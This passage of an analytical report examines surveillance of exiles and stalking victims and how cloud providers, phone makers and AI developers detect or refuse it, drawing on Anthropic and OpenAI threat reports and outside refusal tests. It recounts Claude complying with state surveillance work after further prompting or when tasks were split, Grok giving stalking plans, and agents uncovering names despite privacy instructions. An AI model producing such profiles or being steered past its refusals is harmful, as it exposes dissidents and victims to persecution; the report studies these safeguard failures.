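Removing material from a repository can also draw attention to it. In November 2024 an employee of Hugging Face, the main repository for AI models, published a collection of a million public Bluesky posts there. He took it down after users objected, but other people soon uploaded larger collections. A repository also can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

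### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A cloud provider has more power over a customer than a repository does, because the customer needs the provider's servers every day. The best-documented case of a provider using that power against state surveillance involves Microsoft and Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit similar to the US National Security Agency.

Unit 8200 reportedly began storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in 2022. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner, describes a system that let officers replay and analyse the calls of an entire population. Sources put the archive, held in a Dutch data centre, at up to 8,000 terabytes. Intelligence sources said officers used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza, according to The Decoder's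 *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

Microsoft missed this in its first review. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms, but said it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the business and human rights think tank IHRB, says the review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least".

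The Guardian published its investigation with two Israeli outlets on 6 August 2025. Nine days later Microsoft opened a formal review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled specific storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft's other work for the Israeli government, including cybersecurity, continued.

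The investigators reviewed Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents and emails, but never opened the ministry's files. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report by showing that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. But no one can tell from storage bills whether the files are intercepted calls or satellite images. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments.

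This limits how much a cloud provider can discover by itself. If Microsoft read customers' files to look for surveillance, it would also read the files of hospitals, newspapers and exile groups. Without such searches, it depends on journalists and whistleblowers for the kind of evidence that led to this cut-off.

### Where the recordings went

The cut-off came seven weeks after the Guardian's report, and by then the recordings had probably left Microsoft's servers. Sources told the Guardian that the unit moved them out of the Netherlands in early August and planned to put them on Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Microsoft has since confirmed that the customer now stores the data with another provider, without naming the customer or the provider.

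Microsoft may have made the transfer easier. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) describes a complaint by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties to Ireland's data protection regulator. The complaint includes screenshots from whistleblowers that purport to show the transfer starting the day after the Guardian's report. The council says Microsoft raised the ministry's storage quotas, which cap how much data a customer can move at once, and opened its review only after the transfer was complete. Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that this customer chose to move it, and that the transfer did not impede the investigation.

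If the council's dates and the Guardian's highest figure are both right, the unit moved about 1,000 terabytes a day for eight days. A provider could notice that rate, more than 90 gigabits per second, without opening a file. Microsoft would have had trouble justifying a seizure of the recordings based on a newspaper article, but refusing to raise a quota is a much milder step. It might have kept some of the evidence within reach of European regulators for longer.

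The regulator was still assessing the complaint in December 2025. European privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or about $11 billion for Microsoft.

In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel left after an internal inquiry into its work with the defence ministry. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports a claim that local managers hadn't been fully open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. It also reports an estimate that defence units had moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google. The ministry and Microsoft were reportedly still interested in renewing their contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

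Microsoft finished its inquiry in June. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that the findings hadn't changed and that the ministry had been free to present evidence that it had followed the rules. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) adds that Microsoft will change how it oversees employees who hold foreign security clearances. The main failure in the first review seems to have been that headquarters didn't learn what local staff knew, and these measures could help correct that.

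Lawfare argues that the case shows private companies can use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance. But this one seems to have moved the surveillance rather than ended it. The unit lost some AI services and presumably had to rebuild part of its system, but no public evidence shows that it stopped collecting or analysing calls. If it did move 8,000 terabytes in about a week, a small monitoring company with a few terabytes could easily change providers.

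The next provider may also find it harder to cut the customer off. Amazon and Google serve the Israeli government under a 2021 contract called Nimbus. Leaked documents described in The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* indicate that the contract bars them from imposing sanctions like Microsoft's, even if their own policies change. Microsoft also bid for the contract and lost partly because it rejected some of Israel's terms, according to Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*. Other governments that saw Microsoft act may now ask for similar protection before they sign cloud contracts.

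### Phones that notice trackers

A watcher can't avoid a warning from the target's own phone by switching hosts. The most common example is the alert for unknown Bluetooth trackers such as AirTags.

A tracker regularly broadcasts a short signal. Nearby phones pick it up and report their own location, which shows the owner where the tracker is. The phone of someone carrying a stalker's tracker can also pick up the signal. If that phone keeps detecting the same tracker in different places, away from the tracker's owner, it warns the person and helps them find the device. Since 2024, iPhones and Android phones have used a common standard, so each can detect compatible trackers made for the other.

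A tracker attached to a set of keys regularly changes the identifier in its signal to prevent strangers from following the owner. This also makes it harder for a stalking victim's phone to recognise that it has been near the same tracker all afternoon.

Even ordinary trackers can go unnoticed for some time. In the tests described in *AirCatch* (2026), alerts took at least 30 minutes and sometimes more than an hour. If a stalker slips a tracker into a woman's bag at work and she gets home in 20 minutes, the stalker will know her address before her phone warns her. The alert is more useful against someone who wants to follow her for weeks.

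AirGuard, a free app from university researchers, warned users about trackers sooner than Apple's or Google's built-in systems. Phone makers could probably shorten the delay, but a phone that warns after ten minutes might also flag the trackers on other train passengers' keys.

Altered trackers are harder to detect. When the researchers made trackers change identifiers quickly and transmit less often, phones either gave no alert during the test or alerted only after a long delay. Few stalkers could make these changes themselves, but others could buy an altered tracker.

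A stalker can also choose a brand with weaker alerts. *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025) explains that a person has to install Tile's app and start a scan by hand to find an unwanted Tile. The scan lasts about ten minutes and stops if the user leaves the screen. Someone who doesn't already suspect a tracker is unlikely to do this.

Secretly attaching a tracker to someone is a crime in England and Wales, but Nurse and Sugiura point out that the practice continues despite convictions. Alerts can help the police as well as the victim, because police can ask Apple for details of the account linked to an AirTag's serial number.

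Finding the device or app can also put the victim in danger. Jadhav and colleagues warn that if a victim removes stalkerware, the abuser may notice and become more violent. A phone that detects stalkerware should therefore explain the risk and direct the victim to help before offering to delete it.

### Warning people whom states attack

People targeted by government spyware have few ways to discover it themselves. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Citizen Lab researchers describe Carine Kanimba, a Rwandan activist in Belgium and the United States, who learned in 2021 that her phone was infected with Pegasus. A forensic examination showed the spyware had probably been active while she met European officials to discuss freeing her imprisoned father.

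Apple and Google now warn some of these targets. Apple began in 2021 and focuses on mercenary spyware, costly tools such as Pegasus that companies sell to governments. It emails and messages the targets and shows a notice when they sign in to their Apple account. It also recommends Lockdown Mode, which turns off phone features that spyware often exploits.

Google has warned account holders about government-backed attacks since 2012, and it sent more than 50,000 warnings in the first nine and a half months of 2021. Many of its warnings are about phishing, an attempt to trick someone into giving up a password, which Google may already have blocked. Apple's alerts are usually about rarer and more expensive attacks, so a recipient has stronger reason to get the phone examined.

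Neither company tells recipients exactly how it detected the attack, and Google delays its warnings so that attackers can't work out how they were caught. WhatsApp kept similar details secret in its case against NSO and lost its contempt motion. Secrecy is less of a problem for warnings, because a company can warn a user without proving anything to a judge. But it leaves recipients with little to help them decide whether an alert is a false alarm.

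These warnings let the target replace the phone, warn contacts and look for help, but the government can still try again, perhaps through another app or a relative's phone.

### When the target is not a customer

An AI company can't warn an exile this way if its only customer is the watcher. To contact the exile directly, the company might have to identify someone who is hiding from a government, which would create a record that a hacker could steal or a court could demand. Warning whole communities, as Citizen Lab proposes, avoids this problem, but a particular exile wouldn't learn from such a warning that a government has a file on them.

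The data platform may be better able to deliver the warning. When Meta removed accounts linked to Cobwebs and six other surveillance companies in December 2021, it also alerted about 50,000 people it believed the companies had targeted. An AI company that found Reddit usernames in a watcher's files could pass them to Reddit, which could message those accounts without knowing their owners' names. The exile would get a specific warning, but the AI company would have to give another company a list of people a government was watching.

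## How well developers detect and refuse surveillance

An AI company must notice that a user is watching an exile before it can alert Reddit. The evidence on how often developers notice comes from their reports on customers they have banned, and from outside tests of whether chatbots will help someone find or profile a private person.

### From a refusal to a ban

Suppose a contractor pastes 25 social-media posts into a chatbot and asks for each author's city and politics. The first control is the model's refusal, which can come before any of the developer's employees know about the contractor. But the model usually has access only to the current conversation, so it can't take into account another 25 posts that the same customer sent in another conversation an hour earlier.

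The developer may also run classifiers, which are separate programs that score requests and answers for signs of misuse. A high score can block the answer or flag the account. Classifiers work best when harmful requests look different from innocent ones. Anthropic recently introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. A request to sort posts by political leaning is harder to classify because pollsters make the same request.

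Reviewing an account's activity over time can reveal more, such as that the contractor sends batches all day in one format and that a dozen other accounts use identical instructions. Investigators can then read the flagged conversations, compare them with public information, and ban the account and any others they can link to it. The developer may also share indicators, such as usernames, web addresses and document templates, so that other companies can look for the same people.

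Some developers also block whole countries. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, and Anthropic doesn't allow it from Iran, but customers in both countries got around the blocks with VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

### What Anthropic caught

Nearly all the surveillance customers in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report were state-aligned, and most targeted dissidents and exile communities. Anthropic caught one of them early, in June, and banned its account. The customer was building a commercial platform to profile social-media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic attributes the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, or to someone acting for it. The customer gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each. It had also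 created more than 255 fake social-media accounts, which Anthropic believes were still unused.

Investigators compared this activity with an S2T brochure that journalists had found in leaked Colombian military files and described in 2023. The brochure offered to use fake accounts to enter private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, copy their member lists and eventually break into members' devices. Anthropic found no evidence that the customer had reached those stages against real targets. Banning the customer at that point may have protected people nobody had contacted yet, though the customer could have continued with another model.

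Other operations were already part of an agency's daily work. Anthropic banned a cluster of accounts, linked to Chinese city-level police and state security bodies, that used Claude for "stability maintenance", the Chinese government's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. One user, apparently a police academy student, asked for a weekly report and Claude refused. After further prompting, Claude produced guidance naming ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning, close monitoring or stopping them from filing petitions.

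A cyber police unit in the same cluster used Claude to run a system that queried a government surveillance database and wrote daily reports on sensitive incidents. A state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings on activists abroad and asked it for the assembly point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The bureau turned its method into a manual for using AI, which suggests that its managers expected other staff to do the same work.

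In Iran, two linked units with ties to paramilitary and domestic security agencies used 16 Claude accounts. One unit analysed 155,216 Twitter posts and identified 39 accounts belonging to opposition figures and Iranians abroad. It also built an interface for a case-management system whose files held people's beliefs, criminal records and social-media accounts. The other unit used Claude to build surveillance software, including a Firefox add-on that was disguised as a prayer-times tool and collected users' identities from social networks.

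### What Claude refused

Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic concedes that its safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. When a programmer asks for help with a database screen, the code looks much the same whether it is for a hospital or a security service.

Claude's refusals followed a similar pattern in an operation against Uyghurs in Syria. A customer who was probably a contractor for Chinese state security had copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups. Claude turned them into profiles of people who might be open to recruitment because of debt or separation from their families. It wrote messages to some of them in Syrian Arabic and translated their replies as they arrived. It declined to help with covert interrogation or to create fake personas on a large scale. Those requests sound the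 worst, but the profiles may have done as much harm, since Chinese authorities could threaten some targets' relatives in Xinjiang.

Anthropic gives a refusal rate for only one customer, an Iranian developer of spyware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine in ten of the developer's openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less reliably when customers divided a project into smaller tasks.

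Some failures occurred even when the purpose of the work was clear. One Chinese contractor told Claude to act as an analyst "serving the government of the People's Republic of China" and had it write briefings that catalogued dissidents and ethnic minorities as threats to stability. Anthropic mentions no refusals in that case. In one of the "stability maintenance" cases, Claude complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it. A model trained to treat a security service's watch list as a warning sign could have declined this work based on the text of the conversations alone. Anthropic says it is using these findings in new safeguards and in training its models.

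The cases are therefore mixed evidence for the view that developers can't recognise surveillance. Lermen and colleagues were right that innocent-looking steps get through. But investigators eventually identified all these customers, often because the customers disclosed so much. For example, one told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

### What the cases leave out

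A company can report only the operations it caught. If Anthropic found ten surveillance customers, it may have missed two or 200, and its report gives no basis for judging which is likelier. Readers therefore can't calculate what share of the customers who attempted surveillance were stopped. Anthropic describes the cases in the report as its most notable and novel, so they aren't a random sample even of those it caught.

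For most of the surveillance cases, Anthropic also doesn't say what first alerted it or how long the customer had been active. Both details would help outsiders judge how well the controls work. A classifier that catches a contractor on the first day prevents much more surveillance than an investigator who finds the same contractor after six months of daily briefings. One Chinese religious-affairs office was using AI to produce thousands of investigations a month, so a delay of a few weeks could affect many people.

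Anthropic also can't tell how much harm it prevented. A banned customer loses access to Claude but keeps the files Claude already produced. In Mali, the finished phone-interception platform didn't need Claude.

None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This could mean that those models have better safeguards, that the customers didn't need such capable models, or that Anthropic missed the customers who used them.

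### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI's reports describe similar customers, though more of them wanted help with plans and paperwork. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) covers a user who wanted promotional material for a tool, supposedly for a government client, that would search six social networks for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs travelled. OpenAI banned both users but couldn't confirm whether anyone had built or used either system.

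Other users asked ChatGPT who was funding an X account critical of the Chinese government, and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. It returned only public information. This protected the funders and organisers, but only because that information didn't identify them. The same behaviour would not protect someone whose name an AI agent could work out from scattered public clues.

A partial answer can also help someone conducting surveillance. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing the data but did not suggest how to collect it. It also refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li.

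OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows that a refusal may achieve little if the developer does nothing else. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user, who still had an account, asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

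This user also had ChatGPT edit their reports on the harassment of dissidents. OpenAI learned from the reports about an effort that involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running locally. A developer that bans a customer at the first suspicious request might never learn this much, but it may be helping the customer while it waits.

OpenAI calls its 2025 cases a "limited snapshot" of individuals using ChatGPT, with no sign of large-scale adoption by institutions. Anthropic, however, reported units and bureaus that had built Claude into their routines. The difference could come from the customers, the growing use of AI agents between the two reports, or what each company looked for and chose to publish. OpenAI's October 2026 report adds little on surveillance because, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*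 (Antoniuk, 2026), it deals with Russian and Iranian propaganda.

### Tests with private people

Outside tests can measure refusals more directly, because the tester knows how many requests they made. In Futurism's December 2025 test, Grok declined only one of the 33 requests. It returned ten correct, current home addresses, according to Business Today (2025). ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined to give addresses. Harrison Dupré's follow-up, *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*, reported that Grok also gave detailed plans for stalking and linked to hotels where the user might "surprise" a celebrity.

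The contrast suggests that a developer can train a model to refuse a plain request for an address, and that xAI hadn't done so effectively. This matters most for preventing stalking, because a stalker may need only one answer. These tests are a year old, so current versions may behave differently.

The tests were also easy for the chatbots that passed. EPIC asked four chatbots, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" All four refused, "at least immediately", but the question didn't include a name or a reason for asking. A stalker is more likely to give the person's name and a false reason, such as looking for a lost relative.

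Ko and colleagues also counted refusals in their experiment with anonymised files. No agent refused the ordinary analysis task. When the researchers openly asked the agents to identify someone, Claude 4.5 still almost never refused. GPT-5 refused a quarter of the time when the clues were places and times and the request named a target, and its success rate in those cases fell from 90% to 65%. It refused only about 5% of the time when the clues were personal traits or preferences. The researchers suggest that locations and timestamps combined with a name look like tracking, while traits look like routine analysis.

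OpenAI's o4-mini, also tested in the study, identified fewer people, mainly because it was worse at matching the clues. A low success rate can therefore make a weak model look careful, and a stronger successor would lose that apparent safety.

Refusals seem to be stricter for faces. *ToolSmith* (2026), which describes a system that builds tools for AI search agents, reports that GPT-5 declined to identify people in photos even when they were public figures. The benchmarks counted refusals as errors, so GPT-5 sometimes scored below a much smaller open-weight model. Here OpenAI accepted that its model would be less useful to legitimate users, such as a reader who wants to know which minister is in a news picture.

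Models usually answer "who wrote this?", even though the request is just as easy to recognise as "who is in this photo?". In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates, and the models rarely refused to identify the author. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

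Reddit usernames aren't real names, and Claude Opus 5.5 failed to identify any Reddit account without earlier activity in the same forum. But a single comment could expose a prolific user who opens a second account to discuss an abusive partner. A developer reviewing the watcher's account is unlikely to notice one ordinary-looking request, so it has almost no control left except refusing that request.

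Developers may have good reasons to allow some questions about who wrote a text, since scholars attribute old manuscripts and editors check for plagiarism. A model could discuss a published novelist's style but decline to name a conference reviewer or link two Reddit accounts. Training a model to make that distinction is harder than training it to refuse all such questions, but it requires much less guesswork about the user's motives than most surveillance requests do.

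A refusal can also come too late to protect the person. When Wen and Li told their agents to respect people's privacy, the share of interviews in which the agents named the person fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the agent had already found it during its search, and 58% still described the details that set the person apart. Anyone who can read the agent's search history could recover some of the names, and a short manual search might reveal others. To prevent this, a developer has to stop the search as well as the final answer.

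### The arithmetic of false alarms

Detecting misuse across all of a developer's users is harder than refusing a single request, because so few users are conducting surveillance. Suppose a developer has ten million users and 100 use its model to watch people. Its detector catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will correctly flag 90 users and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one alert in 100 will be correct.

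The table shows what happens if the developer can reduce the false alarms without missing more of the watchers.

| Share of innocent users flagged | Watchers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

For even half the alerts to be right, the detector could flag no more than about one innocent user in 111,000. Few detectors could be that accurate from individual requests.

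Developers can narrow down the list of flagged accounts by checking in stages. One investigator spending an hour on each account would need about five years to review all 10,090. If an automated review of each account's history first cleared 99% of the innocent users and kept 80 of the 90 watchers, investigators would have about 180 accounts to read, 44% of them belonging to watchers. Citizen Lab's proposal to look for combinations of tasks would work as such a second stage. Each stage misses some watchers, and in this example 20 of the original 100 would escape.

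A developer's response to an alert should depend on how reliable the alert is. A developer can decline a single request on fairly weak evidence, because a mistake wastes only a few minutes of an innocent user's time. A ban can take away someone's livelihood, so it needs stronger evidence. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes a couple who ran an English-teaching business with almost a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over supposed fraud, and a week later it denied their appeal and any further review.

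More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. Meta replies that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff did and catch 10% more violations, and that the bans in the news reports came from older tools. Even if all of this is true, thousands of people could still lose accounts wrongly, because a small error rate across billions of users produces many mistakes.

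An AI developer that banned everyone its surveillance detector flagged would probably disproportionately ban exile groups, human-rights researchers and reporters, because their work can resemble surveillance. These users would need a way to appeal to a person who could review what they were doing.

### Watching the users

To find people who misuse its model, a developer has to examine what everyone asks. Critics object that this is also surveillance, and particularly intimate, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics. De Mello Barreto (2025) notes in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that US courts increasingly protect sensitive digital records held by companies, and that conversations with AI may reveal more than the phone location records at issue in *Carpenter v. United States*.

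The threat reports give some idea of what investigators see. In a case about romance scams, OpenAI mentions that users had described themselves as scammers when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. The detail helped identify a criminal network, but it came from a conversation unrelated to the scam. If a detector flags an innocent user's account by mistake, investigators might read equally private conversations.

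Anthropic says it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services", and that its findings help other developers, governments and civil society defend themselves. OpenAI argues that its investigations protect people now and show how authoritarian governments might abuse future models. These are good reasons to look for abusive customers, but they don't determine how much of an innocent user's history an employee may read, how long the company may keep it or when police may obtain it.

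Developers can also cite their users' consent to having messages read. US communications law lets a provider look at messages with consent, in the ordinary course of business, or to protect its own rights and property. But companies usually get consent through privacy policies, and de Mello Barreto notes that people often question whether this is legally enough.

Monitoring by a developer differs from state surveillance because a developer can close an account but can't arrest anyone, though it can give what it finds to a government that can. An exile who uses a chatbot to plan a protest has to trust both the developer and any authority that can demand its records. That trust may also depend on how the company behaves elsewhere. Boguslaw (2026), in *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, reports from job postings and interviews that Anthropic monitors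 activists near its executives and protests near its buildings, and that it sometimes reports people to the police before any crime. Anthropic didn't respond to the magazine that published the story. The reported monitoring is physical security work, separate from reading customers' chats, but it might reasonably make activists hesitate to confide in the company.

de Mello Barreto suggests safeguards for any monitoring that the law might require. Automated systems would scan only for defined signs of danger, and companies couldn't pass on unflagged conversations in bulk. They would delete the data after a set period unless a warrant preserved it, an independent board would check that the scanning didn't spread to other purposes, and users could sue over improper access.

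He designed these limits for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. They suit surveillance less well, because its signs are vaguer and a detector would have to examine ordinary political and personal conversations. A developer could reduce the intrusion by first checking less revealing information, such as the number of requests and whether accounts use the same template, and having staff read conversations only when several signals suggest surveillance.

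### Sharing what one company finds

A banned customer can open an account with another developer that doesn't know about the ban. Companies already warn each other informally. Anthropic found a political influence campaign in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI about a user who kept returning to its service, and OpenAI began one of its investigations with a lead from Meta. Both examples concern propaganda, but the same approach could help with surveillance. Anthropic and OpenAI each found customers working against Teacher Li's X account, and comparing indicators might show whether the same people were behind both efforts.

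Sometimes a developer sees surveillance requests from another company's customers. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their users' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. One request, from a user with likely links to the Chinese military, included surveillance footage of a person being tracked. Anthropic could block the accounts that forwarded the request, but only the Chinese company could ban the user.

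De Mello Barreto argues for a central reporting system to replace these occasional tips. One model is the US law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online services to report such material to a national centre if they find it, but doesn't require them to search for it. Courts have accepted this arrangement partly because a company that searches by choice isn't acting for the government. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have created a similar rule for AI by requiring developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it.

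A duty only to report could make companies look less carefully, because they would only have to report what they find. It could even encourage them to design services they can't monitor, for example by running models on users' own devices. The other model he considers, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, goes further by making banks keep records of customers and transactions, as well as report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. A similar law for AI would preserve evidence but also create a large store of private conversations.

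Reports of surveillance would need more care than reports of child abuse images, which are illegal no matter who holds them. A list of political posts may belong to a secret police unit or to exiles studying that unit. If one developer wrongly labelled an exile group as a surveillance operation and other developers acted on the label, the group could lose access to every major model at once.

Shared indicators can spread mistakes in the same way. Anthropic linked two of its Chinese cases partly through a commercial VPN server used in both. Thousands of other people may connect through the same server, including dissidents hiding from the same police. Another developer could reasonably treat the address as a reason to look more closely at an account, but not to ban it.

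## What limiting access to a tool achieves

Developers that share indicators can cut off innocent customers because they have to infer what customers are doing from the traces left behind. The maker of a specialised surveillance tool can avoid some of this guesswork by choosing its customers in advance, such as by selling only to police or closing a public website. A stalker who can't open the tool can't reword a refused request and try again. How much this protects people depends on what else the stalker can use and how the approved customers behave.

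### GeoSpy closes to the public

GeoSpy, now called Raven, uses clues such as vegetation, building styles and road surfaces to work out where a photo was taken. According to heise's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation*, Graylark Technologies developed it for public authorities, but anyone could open a free account. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* reports that the public used it for months and that some people asked for help stalking specific women. Graylark's founder pushed back against those requests, but the company did not close public access until January 2025, after 404 Media contacted him for comment.

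The closure mainly affected people who couldn't figure out for themselves where a photo was taken. Professional investigators can do this from the photo's background, but the skill can take years to learn, and someone who had to ask others to find a woman probably didn't have it. The closure came too late for any woman a user had already located.

Police were interested in GeoSpy before it closed to the public. In October 2024 an official in the Los Angeles Police Department's Robbery-Homicide division asked Graylark for "one seat/license (me)", according to 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes ‘GeoSpy’, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds*. Police emails described in 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* later confirmed that Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office had bought access. Graylark probably lost little by closing GeoSpy to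 the public, because it gave up its free users but kept the customers it had built the tool for.

Selling only to police also does not restrict what they use the tool for. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation distinguished between locating a photo that is evidence of a serious crime and using GeoSpy in bulk on people who are not suspected of a crime. He also feared that officers would arrest bystanders because of a wrong location. Graylark's founder has shared a video about using the tool in relation to undocumented immigrants in Los Angeles.

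General chatbots now offer much of what the public lost when Graylark closed the GeoSpy site. According to heise, GeoSpy could identify a city or area at the time, but not a street. By April 2025, ChatGPT users were posting examples of OpenAI's o3 model guessing where their photos were taken, and Grainge and colleagues found that general models could often locate such photos. The closure therefore prevented the public from finding the rough location of photos for only about three months.

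The version sold to police became much more precise and can sometimes find a specific address, even from an indoor photo with no window. A chatbot would struggle to do that without a large collection of interior photos to compare, though an agent that searches rental listings might manage it for some homes. Keeping this ability from the public still protects people, since stalkers' targets have often posted photos taken inside their homes.

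### Face search, restricted and open

Clearview AI used to let more kinds of people search its database of faces. Before 2020 its investors and their friends had the app, and one billionaire used it to identify a man his daughter was dining with. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union under Illinois's biometric privacy law, agreeing to permanently stop giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to the database. It also agreed to stop offering police officers free trials without their employers' approval, and not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

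The settlement still lets Clearview sell to its main customers, federal agencies and police in other states. But a court can enforce the settlement if Clearview starts selling to the general public again, whereas Graylark chose to close its website and could reopen it whenever it wanted.

PimEyes sells face search subscriptions to anyone. Under its terms, users may search only for themselves, but PimEyes has no reliable way to know whose face a user has uploaded. People can ask it to leave them out of the results, but only if they know about the site and give it a photo. The opt-out may also miss pictures taken from another angle or years earlier. In 2023 PimEyes began blocking searches for children's faces, using software that estimates age. By then it had also blocked users in 27 countries, including China, Iran and Russia, so that governments couldn't use it to identify protesters. A security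 service could get around the block with a VPN.

PimEyes blocks searches for children's faces, which shows that it can restrict whose face people search for without knowing why they are searching. To limit adults to searching for their own faces, it would have to check that the uploaded face belonged to the customer, for example with a live video. This would stop most stalkers, but also reporters and people trying to find out who is behind a fake dating profile.

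A stalker who can't buy Clearview can still use PimEyes or FaceCheck.ID. The settlement does keep a stronger database from private buyers, because Clearview's database draws on social networks, which PimEyes says it doesn't search. But FaceCheck.ID returns social-media profiles. In 2024 two Harvard students connected PimEyes to camera glasses and a language model, and could identify strangers they passed in the street. They didn't publish their code, but anyone could buy all the components.

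Restricting Clearview to police hasn't prevented personal use. In 2024 an officer in Evansville, Indiana, resigned after an audit found that he had used it to look up people from social media. He had entered real case numbers to make the searches look official.

### Police who stalk with Flock

Flock Safety's licence-plate network provides much more evidence about misuse by approved customers. Police departments agree in their contracts to use it only for "bona fide investigations", and each department decides which officers get a login. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a reprint of a *Washington Post* investigation, found at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of or charged with misusing plate readers. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on partners, former partners, those people's new partners,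 or women they wanted to meet. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the 50 cases.

Flock has 140,000 active users, so 46 officers would be about one in 3,000. But this counts only the officers who were caught, and the number has risen quickly. By early September the Institute for Justice's database of plate-reader abuse listed 197 incidents, though some were mistaken stops rather than deliberate misuse. By mid-November WSB-TV's *2 former officers arrested, accused of misusing Flock cameras* (2026) had counted at least 40 officers arrested or investigated in Georgia alone. That count may be high because many departments there had recently started auditing their searches, rather than because Georgia's police are worse than others.

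Police officers misused databases long before Flock's plate readers. A decade ago, the Associated Press found hundreds of cases in which officers had looked up romantic partners, neighbours and journalists, according to The Marshall Project (2026). Registration records give officers a car owner's address, and plate readers also show them where the car has been.

Marci Bakely, who lives in Georgia, noticed that her former boyfriend, a police chief, seemed to know when she was at the shops or the doctor. She put up cameras at home and had a mechanic search her car for trackers three times. He eventually told her he had used Flock. He claimed to have looked only once, but the search logs recorded about 600 searches for her and her teenage daughter. A judge refused her a restraining order because she couldn't prove continuing abuse.

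Access can also spread beyond the people a department has approved. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, from the Institute for Justice, describes an Indianapolis officer who allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. In San Jose, an officer allegedly tracked a domestic-violence victim for her abuser. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes a former sheriff's office employee who allegedly searched the office's system more than 60 times after leaving. Closing that account when he left would have stopped him, but not the San Jose officer, whose login was valid.

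### How the cases came to light

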